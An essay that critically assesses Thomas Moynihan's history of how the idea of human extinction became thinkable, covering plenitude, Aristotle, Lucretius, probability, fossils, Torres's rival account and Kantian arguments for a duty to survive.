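# Thomas Moynihan's thesis that human extinction was a modern discovery

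## The thesis, and the older belief that humanity could not disappear for good

*X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* (2020) is a history of the idea that humanity might die out. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas who works in Britain, developed it from his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The intellectual discovery of human extinction*, which he completed in 2018 and deposited in 2019. By the time the book appeared, he was working with the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied threats to humanity's survival.

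People have told stories about the end of the world throughout recorded history. Moynihan claims that until about the eighteenth century, none of these stories was about human extinction. In the introduction to *X-Risk* (Urbanomic), he describes extinction as an idea "entirely unavailable for the greater part of our existence as a species". In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), an article adapted from the book, he writes more bluntly that the idea "did not, and could not, exist until a few centuries ago".

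Moynihan's thesis depends largely on the claim that earlier people could not have thought of human extinction. In 80,000 Hours' *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, a podcast interview from June 2021, he distinguishes ideas that people happened not to have from ideas they were unable to have, and says that a historian of ideas is often trying to show inability. One clear passage from 300 BC would refute the claim that nobody thought of extinction before 1700. To show that nobody could have thought of it, Moynihan has to identify a belief that rules out extinction and that nearly everyone held.

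### Apocalypse and extinction

Moynihan uses "extinction" to mean the permanent end of humanity in a universe that continues without it and in which that end serves no purpose. An apocalypse, by contrast, completes a moral or divine order. The word comes from the Greek for "unveiling". At the Christian Last Judgement, God separates good souls from bad, justice is finally done, and conscious life continues elsewhere. The write-up of another 2021 interview, Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, compares this to a mass evacuation. Moynihan sums up the difference as "apocalypse secures a sense of an ending, extinction anticipates the ending of sense". When the newsletter Anti-Apocalyptus asked him how religious ideas of apocalypse relate to existential risk (the modern term for a threat of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential),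 he answered that there was no relation at all.

Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that the modern idea of human extinction has three parts: the world can suffer a real loss of value, the physical cosmos can continue aimlessly without people, and humanity's end can be meaningless. He had not yet found all three together in any earlier mythology or religion.

The most awkward case he mentions is that of the Aztecs. By his account, they believed that they lived under the fifth and final sun, and that the whole universe would end unless they kept offering sacrifices to the gods. He has seen it said that no other universe would follow. The loss in that story is real and permanent, but the cosmos does not outlive humanity, and it ends because people stopped offering sacrifices. The Aztec belief therefore had only one of the three features, and by Moynihan's definition it was not an idea of extinction.

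That verdict is open to objection. Moynihan had written in 2020 that in the ancient mythologies meaning always survives somewhere, whether in an afterlife, in humanlike gods or in a rebirth of creation, but a last sun with nothing after it offers no rebirth. People who thought that everything could end for good, and who killed to prevent it, had much of what matters in practice about the idea of extinction, although they lacked the idea of an indifferent universe that carries on. Adding that requirement to the definition makes it easier to show that nobody met it before a given date. Moynihan also acknowledges that he kept the book to the Western tradition because he found too little scholarship in English on the others, so his statement about "any" earlier tradition rests on a search that was still under way.

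### The principle of plenitude

What was the obstacle, then, in the West? Religion is the obvious candidate, and Moynihan thinks it explains too little. The Roman poet Lucretius and the Arab poet al-Ma'arri thought in materialist or atheistic terms, and on his reading neither grasped extinction or its severity. He blames a deeper assumption, which the historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy named the principle of plenitude in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936). This is the doctrine that whatever can happen does happen at some time. Moynihan distinguishes three strengths of it:

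- Whatever can happen will happen.
- Whatever can happen will happen reliably and repeatedly.
- Whatever can happen is happening now, and always will be.

The name suggests abundance, but a world with very few possibilities satisfies the principle too, so long as each of them gets its turn.

Moynihan argues that the doctrine, which looks arbitrary to a modern reader, follows from a natural way of defining possibility. On this temporal view, "possible" means "true at some time" and "necessary" means "true at all times", so the weakest form of plenitude is true by definition. On the logical view, something is possible if it involves no contradiction, even if it never happens. Moynihan thinks that reaching the logical view took hard philosophical work, which he dates to the late Middle Ages, and that before then everybody held the temporal view without noticing.

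From this he argues that humanity is permanent. Humans exist now, so humanity is possible. What is possible happens sometimes, and this applies to the future as well as the past. Therefore, however long the gap, humans will exist again.

This does not follow. Write H(t) for "there are humans at time t". On the temporal view, humanity is possible just in case H(t) is true for at least one t. The present moment supplies one, and it would go on supplying one if the last human died tomorrow and no other ever lived. To bring humans back, the argument needs the form of plenitude on which possibilities recur:

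1. If something is possible, then after any given time there is a later time at which it happens.
2. There are humans now, so humanity is possible.
3. Suppose that humanity dies out for good at time T, so that H(t) is false for every t after T.
4. By 1 and 2, there is a time after T at which there are humans.
5. That contradicts 3. So humanity cannot die out for good.

The conclusion depends entirely on Premise 1, which does not follow from defining "possible" as "true at some time". The premise requires a cosmology, such as one in which history runs in cycles. Many ancient thinkers had such a cosmology. The Stoics believed in eternal cosmic cycles, and Moynihan cites Plato's *Laws* for the view that uncountably many civilisations had come and gone. These thinkers could draw the conclusion, but their physics gave them at least as much reason to reject extinction as their logic did.

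Under the weak form, the temporal view implies that "humanity has gone for good" is possible only if it is true at some time. So either extinction will happen, or it never could have. This rules out an extinction that might have happened but didn't, such as a near miss or a catastrophe that somebody averted. A person who held the temporal view could firmly believe that humanity will one day vanish for ever, but would have trouble with the idea of a *risk* of extinction.

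### Aristotle's argument

Moynihan relies mainly on Aristotle, quoting a line from the first book of *On the Heavens* (*De Caelo*), "Anything then which always exists is absolutely imperishable." On his reading, if species could die out and never return, that would already have happened, but the world is full of species, so they are imperishable.

Aristotle's own argument is a little different. He starts from a sitting man, who has the capacity to stand. The man cannot stand while he sits, but he can stand at another time. Suppose that something that exists for infinite time also has the capacity not to exist. There is no other time at which it could exercise that capacity, so if it ever did, it would exist and not exist at once. Since that is impossible, it never had the capacity.

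So whatever always exists cannot perish. This argument leaves open whether humanity always exists, but Aristotle supplies that premise in *On the Generation of Animals*. Animals cannot be eternal as individuals, he reasons, but they can be eternal as species, and so there is "always a class of men". Together, the two arguments imply that human extinction is impossible. In this picture, learning perishes and comes back, but humans are never absent. Hear This Idea cites the *Metaphysics*, where Aristotle supposes that each art and science has probably reached its height and perished "infinitely often".

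Moynihan's gloss, that a possible extinction "would have already happened", also depends on an infinite past. If the world had a beginning, something possible may not have happened yet, so the survival of species so far would not show that extinction is impossible. Aristotle did think that the world was eternal. He also considers the case of something that has always existed and then perishes, and objects, among other things, that nothing could explain why it perished at one moment and not another.

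The same chapter supports the opposite conclusion if humanity has not always existed. Aristotle argues there that whatever comes into being is destructible, and that whatever is destructible is at some time destroyed. By this argument, a human race that had a beginning will end.

### A created world, and then many worlds

Christians believed that God had made the world and that its history ran in a line towards a close. In Moynihan's view, they reached a conclusion like Aristotle's by reasoning from God's goodness. On this reasoning, a perfect maker produces a creation whose overall goodness does not vary, so any loss that people see is either made up for elsewhere or only looks like a loss from where they stand. Augustine allows in the *Enchiridion* that the goodness of created things can grow and shrink, but he says that an unchangeable good governs this changeable one. Thomas Aquinas held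 that God could not have made this world better, since a better one would have been a different world. The fourteenth-century philosopher Nicholas of Autrecourt said that the world is equally perfect at all times, because variation would make it imperfect.

Moynihan uses the term "invariable value" for this belief that nothing can raise or lower the total good in the universe. He called it "indestructible value" until the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that that name covered only losses. If the total is fixed, humanity cannot permanently improve the world either.

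Unlike Aristotle, Christians expected human history on earth to end, but they thought God's goodness ruled out an end that was pointless or a net loss. This reasoning depends surprisingly little on the principle of plenitude, and Augustine is a poor example of someone who accepted it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Modality* (1999), he held that God freely chose the actual world from alternatives that God could have realised but did not will. Those alternatives are possibilities that never happen at any time, which the temporal view forbids. Augustine was writing around the year 400, so not everybody before the late medieval logicians can have been tacitly committed to plenitude. Moynihan could reply that Augustine made an exception for divine power and did not extend it to nature. That reply has some merit, since the temporal view kept a place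 in natural philosophy even after late medieval logicians had dropped it.

According to Moynihan, the new astronomy of Copernicus suited plenitude very well, although it took the earth out of the centre. If the stars are suns, they presumably have planets, and if those planets are like ours, they presumably have inhabitants. Bernard de Fontenelle's *Conversations on the Plurality of Worlds* (1686) described nearby worlds full of inhabitants. The astronomer Edmond Halley thought there might be populated regions inside the earth. Immanuel Kant said he would bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets was inhabited. Until about 1900, Moynihan says, writers often assumed that these beings would be humanlike and would share our moral beliefs.

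Some of this was ordinary induction from the one known case, which needs no doctrine about possibility, but some of it rested on judgments about what would be fitting. In the mid-1700s, for example, the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, asked whether it was not "more worthy" to suppose rational beings everywhere than to leave the universe a desert. Moynihan has this kind of reasoning in mind when he says that people mixed up values with facts.

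The result was an attitude he calls cosmic nonchalance. By Galileo's time people already granted that whole planetary systems could perish, but they were not much troubled, because they believed that whatever was lost here would exist or grow again elsewhere. In Alexander Pope's *Essay on Man*, God looks with the same eye on "now a bubble burst, and now a world". So an educated European in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries could imagine the death of everyone on earth without seeing much reason to mind. This is a weaker claim than saying the idea "could not exist", and Moynihan's own division of the history partly reflects this. In the interview with Anti-Apocalyptus he describes four phases, and only in the earliest, which ends in the 1600s, are people unable to think of a world without human minds.

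### Lucretius as a false friend

Lucretius, who wrote *De rerum natura* in the first century BC, is the best test of Moynihan's thesis because he looks so much like a counterexample. As an Epicurean, he believed that the world is made of atoms and void and that the gods take no part in running it. He says that the world is ageing and will one day fall apart, and that some kinds of creature have already disappeared. Moynihan discounts these creatures as monstrosities that nature had to weed out, not viable species, but the list in Book V also includes animals whose only disadvantage was lacking strength, speed or any use to people.

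Moynihan contrasts them with passages in which Lucretius writes that nothing returns to nothing, that nature renews one thing from another, and that nothing in the totality of things is solitary or unique. Lucretius also tells the reader that "you are bound to admit" there are other worlds elsewhere, with other peoples and other wild beasts.

The passage on other worlds, from Book II, is much better evidence than the lines about nothing returning to nothing, from Book I. If there are other peoples elsewhere, the end of our world is not the end of humankind. The Book I lines are about the conservation of matter. When bodies break up, their atoms go into other bodies, but a species could still vanish for ever.

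Moynihan calls a text like this a "false friend", a term he takes from linguistics. The German word *Gift*, for example, looks like the English "gift" but means "poison". An old passage can seem to describe extinction until the reader finds, perhaps fifty pages later, an assumption that rules it out. An ingenious historian could find such an assumption behind any inconvenient passage, but in Lucretius's case, at least, it is there in the poem.

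It is harder to say whether Lucretius's belief in other inhabited worlds is enough to rule him out as a precursor of the modern idea of extinction. He describes an indifferent cosmos and a purposeless end, but he does not believe that humans live only here. Many people today also suspect that the universe contains other intelligent life, and they still worry about human extinction. Moynihan accepts this, and says that the modern step was to treat populated planets as a matter of probability instead of a certainty. The case for calling Lucretius a false friend therefore rests on the words "bound to admit", which show that he was too sure other worlds were inhabited. He does differ from a modern astronomer in this, but much less than he differs from the Book of Revelation.

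### Lovejoy, Hintikka and what depends on them

Lovejoy, who named the principle of plenitude, thought that Aristotle rejected it. He pointed to a line in the *Metaphysics* where Aristotle says, roughly, that not everything possible need actually exist. Moynihan relies instead on the logician Jaakko Hintikka, who held the opposite view and restated it in *Aristotelian Infinity*, writing that Aristotle "accepted and used, in some form or other" the principle. In Hintikka's version, as von Barandy gives it in *How to Save Aristotle from Modal Collapse* (2013), a statement is always true if and only if it is necessarily true, and always false if and only if it is impossible.

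Strong evidence supports this reading, but some texts seem to contradict it. In *On Interpretation*, Aristotle says that a cloak that could be cut up might wear out first, which seems to be a possibility that never comes true. Von Barandy reports that Hintikka finally concluded that Aristotle either held the principle or was inconsistent. Von Barandy looks for a form of the principle that allows for possibilities that are never realised.

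Moynihan was too confident when 80,000 Hours asked him whether anyone disputed his account of how people used to think. He replied that those who had looked into it agreed that plenitude was the major framework until the late Middle Ages, and disagreed only about the different uses people made of it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists half a dozen competing studies of Aristotle on this point, and notes much controversy over the argument in *De Caelo*. It also describes open disagreement in antiquity. Diodorus Cronus argued around 300 BC that nothing is possible unless it happens, and the Stoics rejected his argument even though they were determinists. Philo, at about the same time, held that something was possible for an object if the object was of a kind to undergo it. However, the ancients do seem to have lacked any worked-out idea that things could be otherwise at the very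 moment when they are as they are.

The dispute hardly matters to the question of what Aristotle believed about extinction. On both Lovejoy's and Hintikka's readings, he thought that there had always been humans and always would be. Lucretius inferred his other peoples from an infinite supply of atoms, and the Christians attributed their fixed sum of value to God. Neither they nor Aristotle needed the temporal view of possibility to be complacent about extinction.

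The dispute affects how to read "could not". If Hintikka is right about Aristotle, and Moynihan is right to extend that reading to everyone else, then people had no way to express the idea of an extinction that might happen but never does. If either is wrong, people before the late Middle Ages could understand the idea and thought it false. *De Caelo* favours this second reading. Aristotle raises the possibility that something that has always existed might later perish, and argues against it for several paragraphs, which he could hardly have done if he had been unable to conceive of it.

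## How extinction became thinkable, and how firm the dating is

Moynihan thinks logic had to change before evidence of extinction could help make it thinkable. In *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought*, Moynihan (2026) says theologians changed logic to protect God's freedom.

### Logic and chance

In 1095 the theologian al-Ghazālī attacked philosophers who held that causes necessitate their effects. He described events that never happen but involve no contradiction. Around 1300 Duns Scotus stated the logical view of possibility outright, calling something contingent if "the opposite of it could be actual at the very moment it occurs". William of Ockham then imagined God removing everything from the world except a single object. A few decades before Scotus, Aquinas had called a world without intellects an impossible supposition.

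These theologians rejected the assumption that whatever never happens is impossible, so they could accept that a world without humans was possible. But they saw no risk of it, because they were sure that God would never make a world without minds.

Probability theory was the next step. People gambled for millennia before anyone worked out the mathematics, a puzzle Moynihan takes from the philosopher Ian Hacking's *The Emergence of Probability* (1975). In the sixteenth century Gerolamo Cardano, who often gambled for a living, treated each throw of the dice as one of a complete set of possible throws, 36 for two dice. Moynihan adds to Hacking's account that, without the logical view, nobody could treat the 35 throws that did not come up as real possibilities.

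The evidence for this is mostly the order of events, and even the order is uncertain. Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that Hacking dated the change to about 1600, but that newer research finds merchants reasoning about probability around 1300. He thinks the earlier date suits his theory. Yet Scotus was only then writing down the logical view, in Latin, for other theologians, and it's hard to see how merchants would have got it from him. Moynihan also mentions that Arabic numerals made the sums practical and that insurance made them profitable, and either of these more ordinary explanations seems at least as good as his.

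### The comet calculation

Probability theory let people treat an unprecedented disaster as neither certain nor impossible. The earliest case Moynihan has found is from 1773, when the French astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated the chance of a comet hitting the earth. Speaking from memory, Moynihan gave the figure as 1 in 73,000 for a comet whose path crosses the earth's orbit.

Simple geometry gives nearly the same number. The earth's orbit is about 940 million kilometres long, and the earth is about 12,740 kilometres across. If a comet crosses the orbit at a random moment, the chance that the earth is in the way is 12,740 divided by 940 million, or about 1 in 74,000. The chance of an impact in a given year also depends on how often such comets arrive.

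The German astronomer Wilhelm Olbers later estimated the average time between impacts. Moynihan remembers his answer as 220 million years. If impacts happen independently of one another, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/220,000,000), which gives:

- about 1 in 2.2 million for a century;
- about 1 in 220 for a million years;
- about 63% for 220 million years.

So there is a 37% chance that 220 million years will pass with no impact. Even then, the chance for the next century would still be 1 in 2.2 million, because an impact doesn't become more likely the longer we go without one.

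Moynihan says that the public misread such averages as scheduled dates. His example is the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevsky, who set a story in the year 4338 with a comet on its way. The example doesn't fit well, because Moynihan recalls Olbers giving 4,000 years as the average interval between close encounters, and 4,000 years from the 1830s, when Odoevsky was writing, is the 5830s. Odoevsky's preface instead cites astronomers' calculations that Biela's comet would meet the earth in 4339. That is a forecast of a particular comet's orbit, which can give a date, as Halley's did when he correctly predicted that his comet would return in 1758. Odoevsky trusted a bad forecast, but he did not necessarily mistake an average for a schedule. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, offered a better example. People hear that a volcano erupts every 200 years on average, notice that 200 years have passed, and conclude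 that an eruption is due, whether or not pressure builds up in that way.

The calculation did not make anyone believe in permanent extinction either. Pierre-Simon Laplace pointed out in 1796 that a small chance of collision accumulates over long periods, but according to Moynihan, he was confident that civilisation would emerge again afterwards.

### What ought to be and what is

Many of Laplace's contemporaries shared his confidence because they felt that the universe would not waste things. Moynihan credits David Hume and Immanuel Kant with undermining this feeling. Hume suggested that if a god had made the world, it might have been an infant god who made it badly. Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that some ideas guide our inquiries without describing anything. For example, we should look for simple explanations, but it doesn't follow that nature is simple. Nor can we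 conclude that nothing valuable can be lost for ever just because that would be good. Moynihan (2020) makes this separation of fact from value central to *Existential risk and human extinction*, his article on the same history in the journal *Futures*.

Logically, this removes the obstacle completely, but historically it removed much less of it. Around 1800 the theologian William Paley still argued that mice and mosquitoes fill the places people leave empty, so the value in the world never drops below a certain level. In the 1840s the popular science writer Robert Chambers said that the purpose of life was to fill every vacant space with some being capable of enjoyment. Kant himself bet on inhabited planets in the same *Critique*. He called this a strong belief rather than knowledge, which is consistent with his distinction but also shows that a reader could accept the distinction and still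 believe in populated planets.

### Fossils

Naturalists, meanwhile, could still doubt that any species had ever died out. They had fossil shells that matched no known living shellfish, but around 1700 the naturalist John Ray suggested that the animals still lived in parts of the sea nobody had searched. The large bones found in Siberia and America were harder to explain this way, because a living mammoth would be harder to overlook than a shellfish. Even so, Thomas Jefferson was confident into the 1790s that mammoths still roamed the unexplored parts of America.

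In that decade the French anatomist Georges Cuvier compared the bones with those of living animals and showed that they came from extinct species. By 1800 he had identified 23 of these species. Robert Hooke and Edmond Halley had proposed prehistoric extinctions as early as the 1680s, but Cuvier supplied the proof.

Some early thinkers accepted that a species could vanish but believed it could come back. In the 1720s the diplomat Benoît de Maillet said that vanished species survived as seeds in the air and might reappear at any time. In 1777 Buffon imagined every living thing dying at once, and concluded that nature would soon produce new ones on the same general plan. The fossil record counts against this, because species that disappear from the rocks do not reappear in later layers. Moynihan writes that scientists accepted irreversible extinction by 1800, and cites his own *Futures* article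 for the date. Darwin later explained, in 1859, that a lost species cannot return because each species needs an unbroken line of parents, and "the link of generations has been broken".

Fossils explain how scientists came to agree about extinction, but not how people first thought of it, since Moynihan's own timeline includes earlier cases. Montesquieu wrote in 1721 of humanity dying out through infertility. In the 1770s Baron d'Holbach wrote that if the earth were destroyed, our species would irreversibly disappear with it. He could conclude this without fossil evidence such as Cuvier's mammoths, because he only had to suppose that human beings belonged to this planet and no other.

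### Condorcet and Mary Shelley

D'Holbach recognized that extinction would be permanent. In the 1790s, the Marquis de Condorcet added the idea that the future would be better than the past, which makes a permanent loss matter more. He expected the material conditions of life to keep improving indefinitely, since knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge, unless something like a displacement of the earth from its orbit stopped the improvement. An earlier French writer, Saint-Pierre, had also predicted continual improvement, but according to Moynihan he did not consider that nature might cut it short. Condorcet's view is incompatible with invariable value because if the total good can rise, a catastrophe can take away goods that nobody has yet enjoyed.

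Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) meets all three parts of Moynihan's definition. A pandemic kills everyone, the loss is real, and the world's ecosystems carry on as before. Her predecessors were less clear about this. Jean-Baptiste de Grainville had published a story of the last man in 1805, and Lord Byron had written a poem in which the whole world freezes and the rest of nature dies too. Shelley spends two volumes on her characters' private lives before humanity dies out in the third, so extinction interrupts the plot without completing it.

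Moynihan calls this the first novel about human extinction in the modern sense. The book is good evidence that the idea was available by 1826 and that a novelist could expect ordinary readers to follow it.

### Why acceptance stayed partial

Scientists then spent much of the next 150 years making catastrophe look unlikely. The geologist Charles Lyell strictly followed uniformitarianism, the rule that geologists should explain the past only by causes they can observe today. The rule was a sensible defence against explaining mountains by Noah's flood, but Lyell took it further and held that every loss in the earth's history is reversed at some other time. He therefore expected iguanodons and ichthyosaurs to reappear when conditions suited them. Moynihan blames an excessive love of simplicity. Lyell had made the mistake Kant described, treating a rule for inquiry as a fact about nature.

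Darwin rejected the idea that extinct species could return, but he kept Lyell's view that nature changes steadily. He thought species die out about as fast as new ones arise, and that apparent mass extinctions are gaps in the fossil record. In his view, species mostly lose out to better-adapted competitors, many of them their own descendants. In an 1860 letter he guessed that if every vertebrate except the reptiles were destroyed, they would in time become as highly developed as mammals, and "possibly more intellectual". A reader who accepted this could think that humanity was replaceable, or that it was too successful to die out without better successors. Moynihan says the Victorians worried much more about degeneration than about extinction.

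For a few decades around 1900, biologists also took seriously a theory called orthogenesis, which held that each species has a built-in youth, middle age and old age. Its supporters argued about whether humanity was young or nearly senile. Under this theory, there was little point in trying to protect a species from accidents, because it would die on schedule anyway.

The evidence that changed this came in 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez reported a thin layer of iridium, a metal rare in the earth's crust, in rocks from the time when the dinosaurs disappeared. They proposed that an asteroid had struck. Sceptical palaeontologists asked where the crater was, and about ten years later researchers identified it under the Yucatán Peninsula in Mexico. The dinosaurs seem to have died out by chance, despite having been very successful.

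Moynihan treats the 1980s as a late stage in the discovery of extinction, but they look more like the recovery of an earlier idea. Lalande, Condorcet and Shelley had imagined accidents that could strike a thriving humanity, and uniformitarian geologists later made the idea of such accidents disreputable. People in 1900 could conceive of extinction, but they had respectable scientific reasons, which turned out to be wrong, for not expecting it to come suddenly.

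### Can the thesis fail?

Moynihan compares his method to palaeontology. Most organisms leave no fossils and most thoughts leave no record, but he thinks enough survives to show the overall pattern. He also borrows a caution from palaeontologists, known as the Signor–Lipps effect, that the oldest known specimen may not have been the first of its kind because the record is incomplete.

This caution weakens his thesis more than he seems to realize, because it means each of his dates is only the latest time by which somebody had the idea. The problem is worst for rare beliefs, and a belief in permanent human extinction would have been rare in Christian Europe, where anyone who held it in 1400 had strong reasons not to write it down.

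Moynihan's thesis would be refuted by a writer from 300 BC whose thoughts on humanity's future were as insightful and detailed as those of Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) is about existential risk. Such a writer would be the equivalent of the Precambrian rabbit that the biologist J.B.S. Haldane reportedly said would shake his confidence in evolution. Moynihan admits that this test is very easy for his thesis to pass.

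This test is much too strict. Mary Shelley and d'Holbach would both fail it, yet Moynihan counts both as having the idea. Haldane's rabbit would be an ordinary animal in rock of the wrong age, so the proper equivalent is an ordinary statement of the idea from the wrong century. A sufficient counterexample would be a writer before 1600, say, who held that people will die out, that they will not return or live on elsewhere, and that the world will continue without them to no purpose. Moynihan could fairly dismiss the passage as a false friend only if the writer's own text, like that of Lucretius, contained an assumption that contradicted it.

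The other difficulty is that the record preserves only some people's thoughts. Wiblin pointed out that almost nothing written by women or slaves survives from ancient Greece and Rome. Moynihan replied that most people lived from day to day and probably weren't thinking about such abstract questions. He may be right, but the lack of writing from these people is hardly evidence about what they were able to think. In his book's subtitle, Moynihan says that "humanity" discovered its own extinction, but his sources support a claim only about educated people in Europe and the Middle East.

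In his 2026 book Moynihan is more careful. He still keeps to the Western tradition, but he names others that he leaves aside, such as that of the Kulin of south-eastern Australia, who believed that their universe would end if they stopped exchanging axes. He now emphasises that for most of history nobody had enough evidence to decide whether what is lost eventually returns. This applies outside the West too, since nobody anywhere had a worldwide fossil record. But it shows only that people could not have *known* that extinction is permanent, and they could presumably still have asked whether it was. Moynihan hasn't given up the stronger claim, since the same book calls the extinction of mind "inconceivable" to medieval thinkers.

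### Torres's rival history

Torres (2024), in *Human Extinction*, organises the same history around "existential moods". Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies threats to civilisation, uses the phrase for a period's general sense of how precarious humanity is. In Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023), Torres describes four abrupt changes:

- In the 1850s, as educated people were losing their religion, physicists worked out from the second law of thermodynamics that the sun would burn out and the universe would run down.
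- In the mid-1950s, hydrogen bombs and the worldwide fallout from the American test Castle Bravo made people fear that humanity would destroy itself. Hiroshima had caused surprisingly little fear of this kind.
- Between 1980 and the early 1990s, the Alvarez hypothesis and the crater persuaded scientists that nature could do it too.
- In this century, many people have come to expect that the worst is still ahead.

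Torres does not argue against Moynihan here, and they agree on much, including that almost everyone in the West once thought humanity was indestructible. Torres distinguishes extinction in the "weak" sense, in which humanity disappears temporarily, from extinction in the "strong" sense, in which it disappears permanently. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes believed in the weak kind. He knew of marine fossils on dry land, inferred that floods regularly cover the earth, and thought that humanity dies out and re-emerges each time.

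Moynihan and Torres disagree about the main obstacle to conceiving of human extinction. Moynihan thinks it was the principle of plenitude, while Torres thinks it was Christianity. On Torres's account, if every person has an immortal soul and humanity is just the sum of all persons, then humanity is immortal too. God's plan also required people to exist for the final judgment.

They also disagree about dates, and Torres's are too late if they are meant to mark the idea's first appearance. Torres says strong extinction entered Western thought in the nineteenth century, through secularisation and the second law of thermodynamics, but d'Holbach had the idea in the 1770s. The Marquis de Sade's *Juliette*, from the 1790s, includes the line "nothing would be more desirable than the total extinction of humankind", which Moynihan's *Cosmic Fichteanism vs Cosmic Sadism* calls the earliest statement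 of its kind. Buffon also had a scientific reason to expect the end of life on earth before thermodynamics. He heated iron balls, timed how long they took to cool, scaled the result up to the size of the planet, and announced in the 1770s that the earth would be habitable for another 93,291 years.

Torres could reply that few people took the early scenarios seriously, and that the important date is when a credible threat became common knowledge. It is reasonable to date that, but Moynihan is looking for the first people who had the idea, while Torres is looking for when it changed how large numbers of people felt.

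The early cases partly support both Torres's and Moynihan's explanations of what made extinction thinkable. D'Holbach and Sade were both militant atheists, which Torres's explanation would predict and which is awkward for Moynihan's view that religion matters little. But the French socialist Louis-Auguste Blanqui, who later called his newspaper *Neither God nor Master*, wrote in 1872 that everything on earth has doubles elsewhere and that our descendants' achievements have all happened before. He had given up God but still didn't believe that humanity could be lost for good, because he thought everything repeats in an infinite universe.

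## The responsibility said to follow, and what reviewers objected to

Moynihan thinks a historian of ideas should do more than describe them. He told Anti-Apocalyptus that history is "an active argument for actions in the present", and a late chapter of *X-Risk* argues that humanity has a duty to prevent its own extinction. He takes the argument from Kant's moral philosophy.

### From Kant to a duty to survive

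Kant held that moral rules do not come from nature, custom or authority. Rational beings give the rules to themselves, and the rules bind them because they can see the reasons for them. Moynihan combines this with the lesson he draws from fossils and comets, that nature will not look after what people value. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Nature does not guarantee that anything valuable will exist or last.
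2. Values are rules that rational beings give themselves.
3. So if there are no rational beings, there are no values.
4. Anyone who holds values must care whether the conditions for having values survive.
5. So rational beings must care whether reason survives.

As far as anyone knows, reason survives only if humanity does. Moynihan calls the resulting duty to preserve humanity "the imperative behind all imperatives", because every other duty needs somebody to carry it out.

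The conclusion depends on premise 4, which is far from obvious. The earlier premises establish only that values depend on reasoners, and many rules depend on people without requiring that people continue to exist. The rules of chess would lapse if nobody played, but they don't oblige anyone to recruit new players. If moral rules are like that, they govern how reasoners behave only while reasoners exist, and an extinction that nobody caused would break none of them.

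Kant offers something stronger, since he thought that rational beings are ends in themselves. However, he explains in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* that people must never act against this end but don't have to bring it about. That forbids killing everyone, but it doesn't clearly require anybody to deflect an asteroid or have children.

The claim that reasoners make their own values also makes it hard to say what would be wrong with an empty universe, because if the claim is true, nothing in one is bad. Moynihan could answer that people can judge such a universe now, just as someone can care what happens to a forest after her death. That seems right, but then the argument rests on what people happen to care about, and a person who doesn't care whether reason survives has not obviously made a mistake.

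*X-Risk* has a chapter on writers who made the discovery Moynihan describes but concluded that humanity should not try to preserve itself. Some thought the world contains too much suffering to be worth continuing, and others thought concern for humanity's survival was a kind of arrogance. Sade wanted humanity to die out, and he knew that nature would not protect it.

The history therefore helps explain why people came to care about extinction, since nobody can work to prevent a loss they believe is impossible. It doesn't show that they *should* care, and Moynihan blurs the difference when he says that humans were "duty-bound to discover" the idea. He also argues that concern about extinction cannot be a fad, because it grew out of centuries of inquiry. That is a fair answer, but a centuries-old concern can still be mistaken.

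He has a better argument that doesn't depend on Kant. Humans correct their errors and pass the corrections on, so they don't yet know what they could achieve or what is worth achieving. If they survive, they can still decide later that humanity should end, whereas extinction is irreversible. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to turn existential risk into a field of study, calls this the option value of civilisation. It gives an undecided person a reason to prevent extinction, but it won't persuade a convinced pessimist, who will object that people and animals go on suffering in the meantime.

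### Maheshwari's objections

The philosopher Kritika Maheshwari welcomed the Kantian argument but doubted that it was complete. Most philosophers who write about extinction are consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their results, and many of them appeal to the happy lives that extinction would prevent. In a *Book review* for the *Intergenerational Justice Review*, Maheshwari (2022) calls Moynihan's alternative original and important. She thinks he has taken a first step towards explaining why it is rational to care about extinction, but that whether he has fully justified trying to prevent it is a separate question.

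She asks the reader to suppose that humanity could survive only by ending all non-rational life on earth. If only rational nature has unconditional value, doing so looks acceptable, yet many people would abhor it. The example is extreme, but people have held this attitude before. Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that Buffon celebrated the killing of wild species as part of bringing the earth to perfection.

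In her next case, humanity can escape annihilation only if some rational agents kill themselves. Kant thought people have a strict duty to themselves not to commit suicide. So a Kantian can't comfortably demand the sacrifice, but would also find it hard to say that everyone must die because suicide is forbidden.

Her objection about possible people is the most serious, because it shows that the book makes two different arguments, one consequentialist and one Kantian. She quotes a passage in which Moynihan calls giving up "the fight to maximise value" an immoral surrender to extinction. Maximising value is the consequentialists' aim, whereas Kant's theory requires respect for persons, and it is unclear whether that includes people who may never exist.

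The aims of keeping reason going and creating the most value can require opposite choices. One example is a choice between a future that is certain to contain ten thousand people and one with a 99% chance of eight billion equally happy people and a 1% chance of extinction. Somebody whose overriding duty is to keep reason going should choose the first. Somebody who wants the most value should choose the second, since its expected population is 7.92 billion. Moynihan can't appeal to both aims without saying which takes priority.

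Maheshwari also asks whether rational machines could replace humanity and what the duty requires of any one person. Humanity doesn't act as a single agent, so somebody has to divide its duty among governments, companies and individuals. Moynihan might treat it as Kant treated the duty to help others, which everyone must take seriously but can choose, to some extent, how and how much to fulfill. That would be sensible, but it is a much looser demand than an imperative behind all imperatives.

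### Moynihan's change of mind

Moynihan had given up part of the argument before this review appeared. In the June 2021 interview, Wiblin pointed out that the book sometimes treats value as existing independently of humans and sometimes says it would vanish with them. Moynihan agreed, saying he had put too much stress on humans giving value to the world and had "imbued too much unique significance on humanity".

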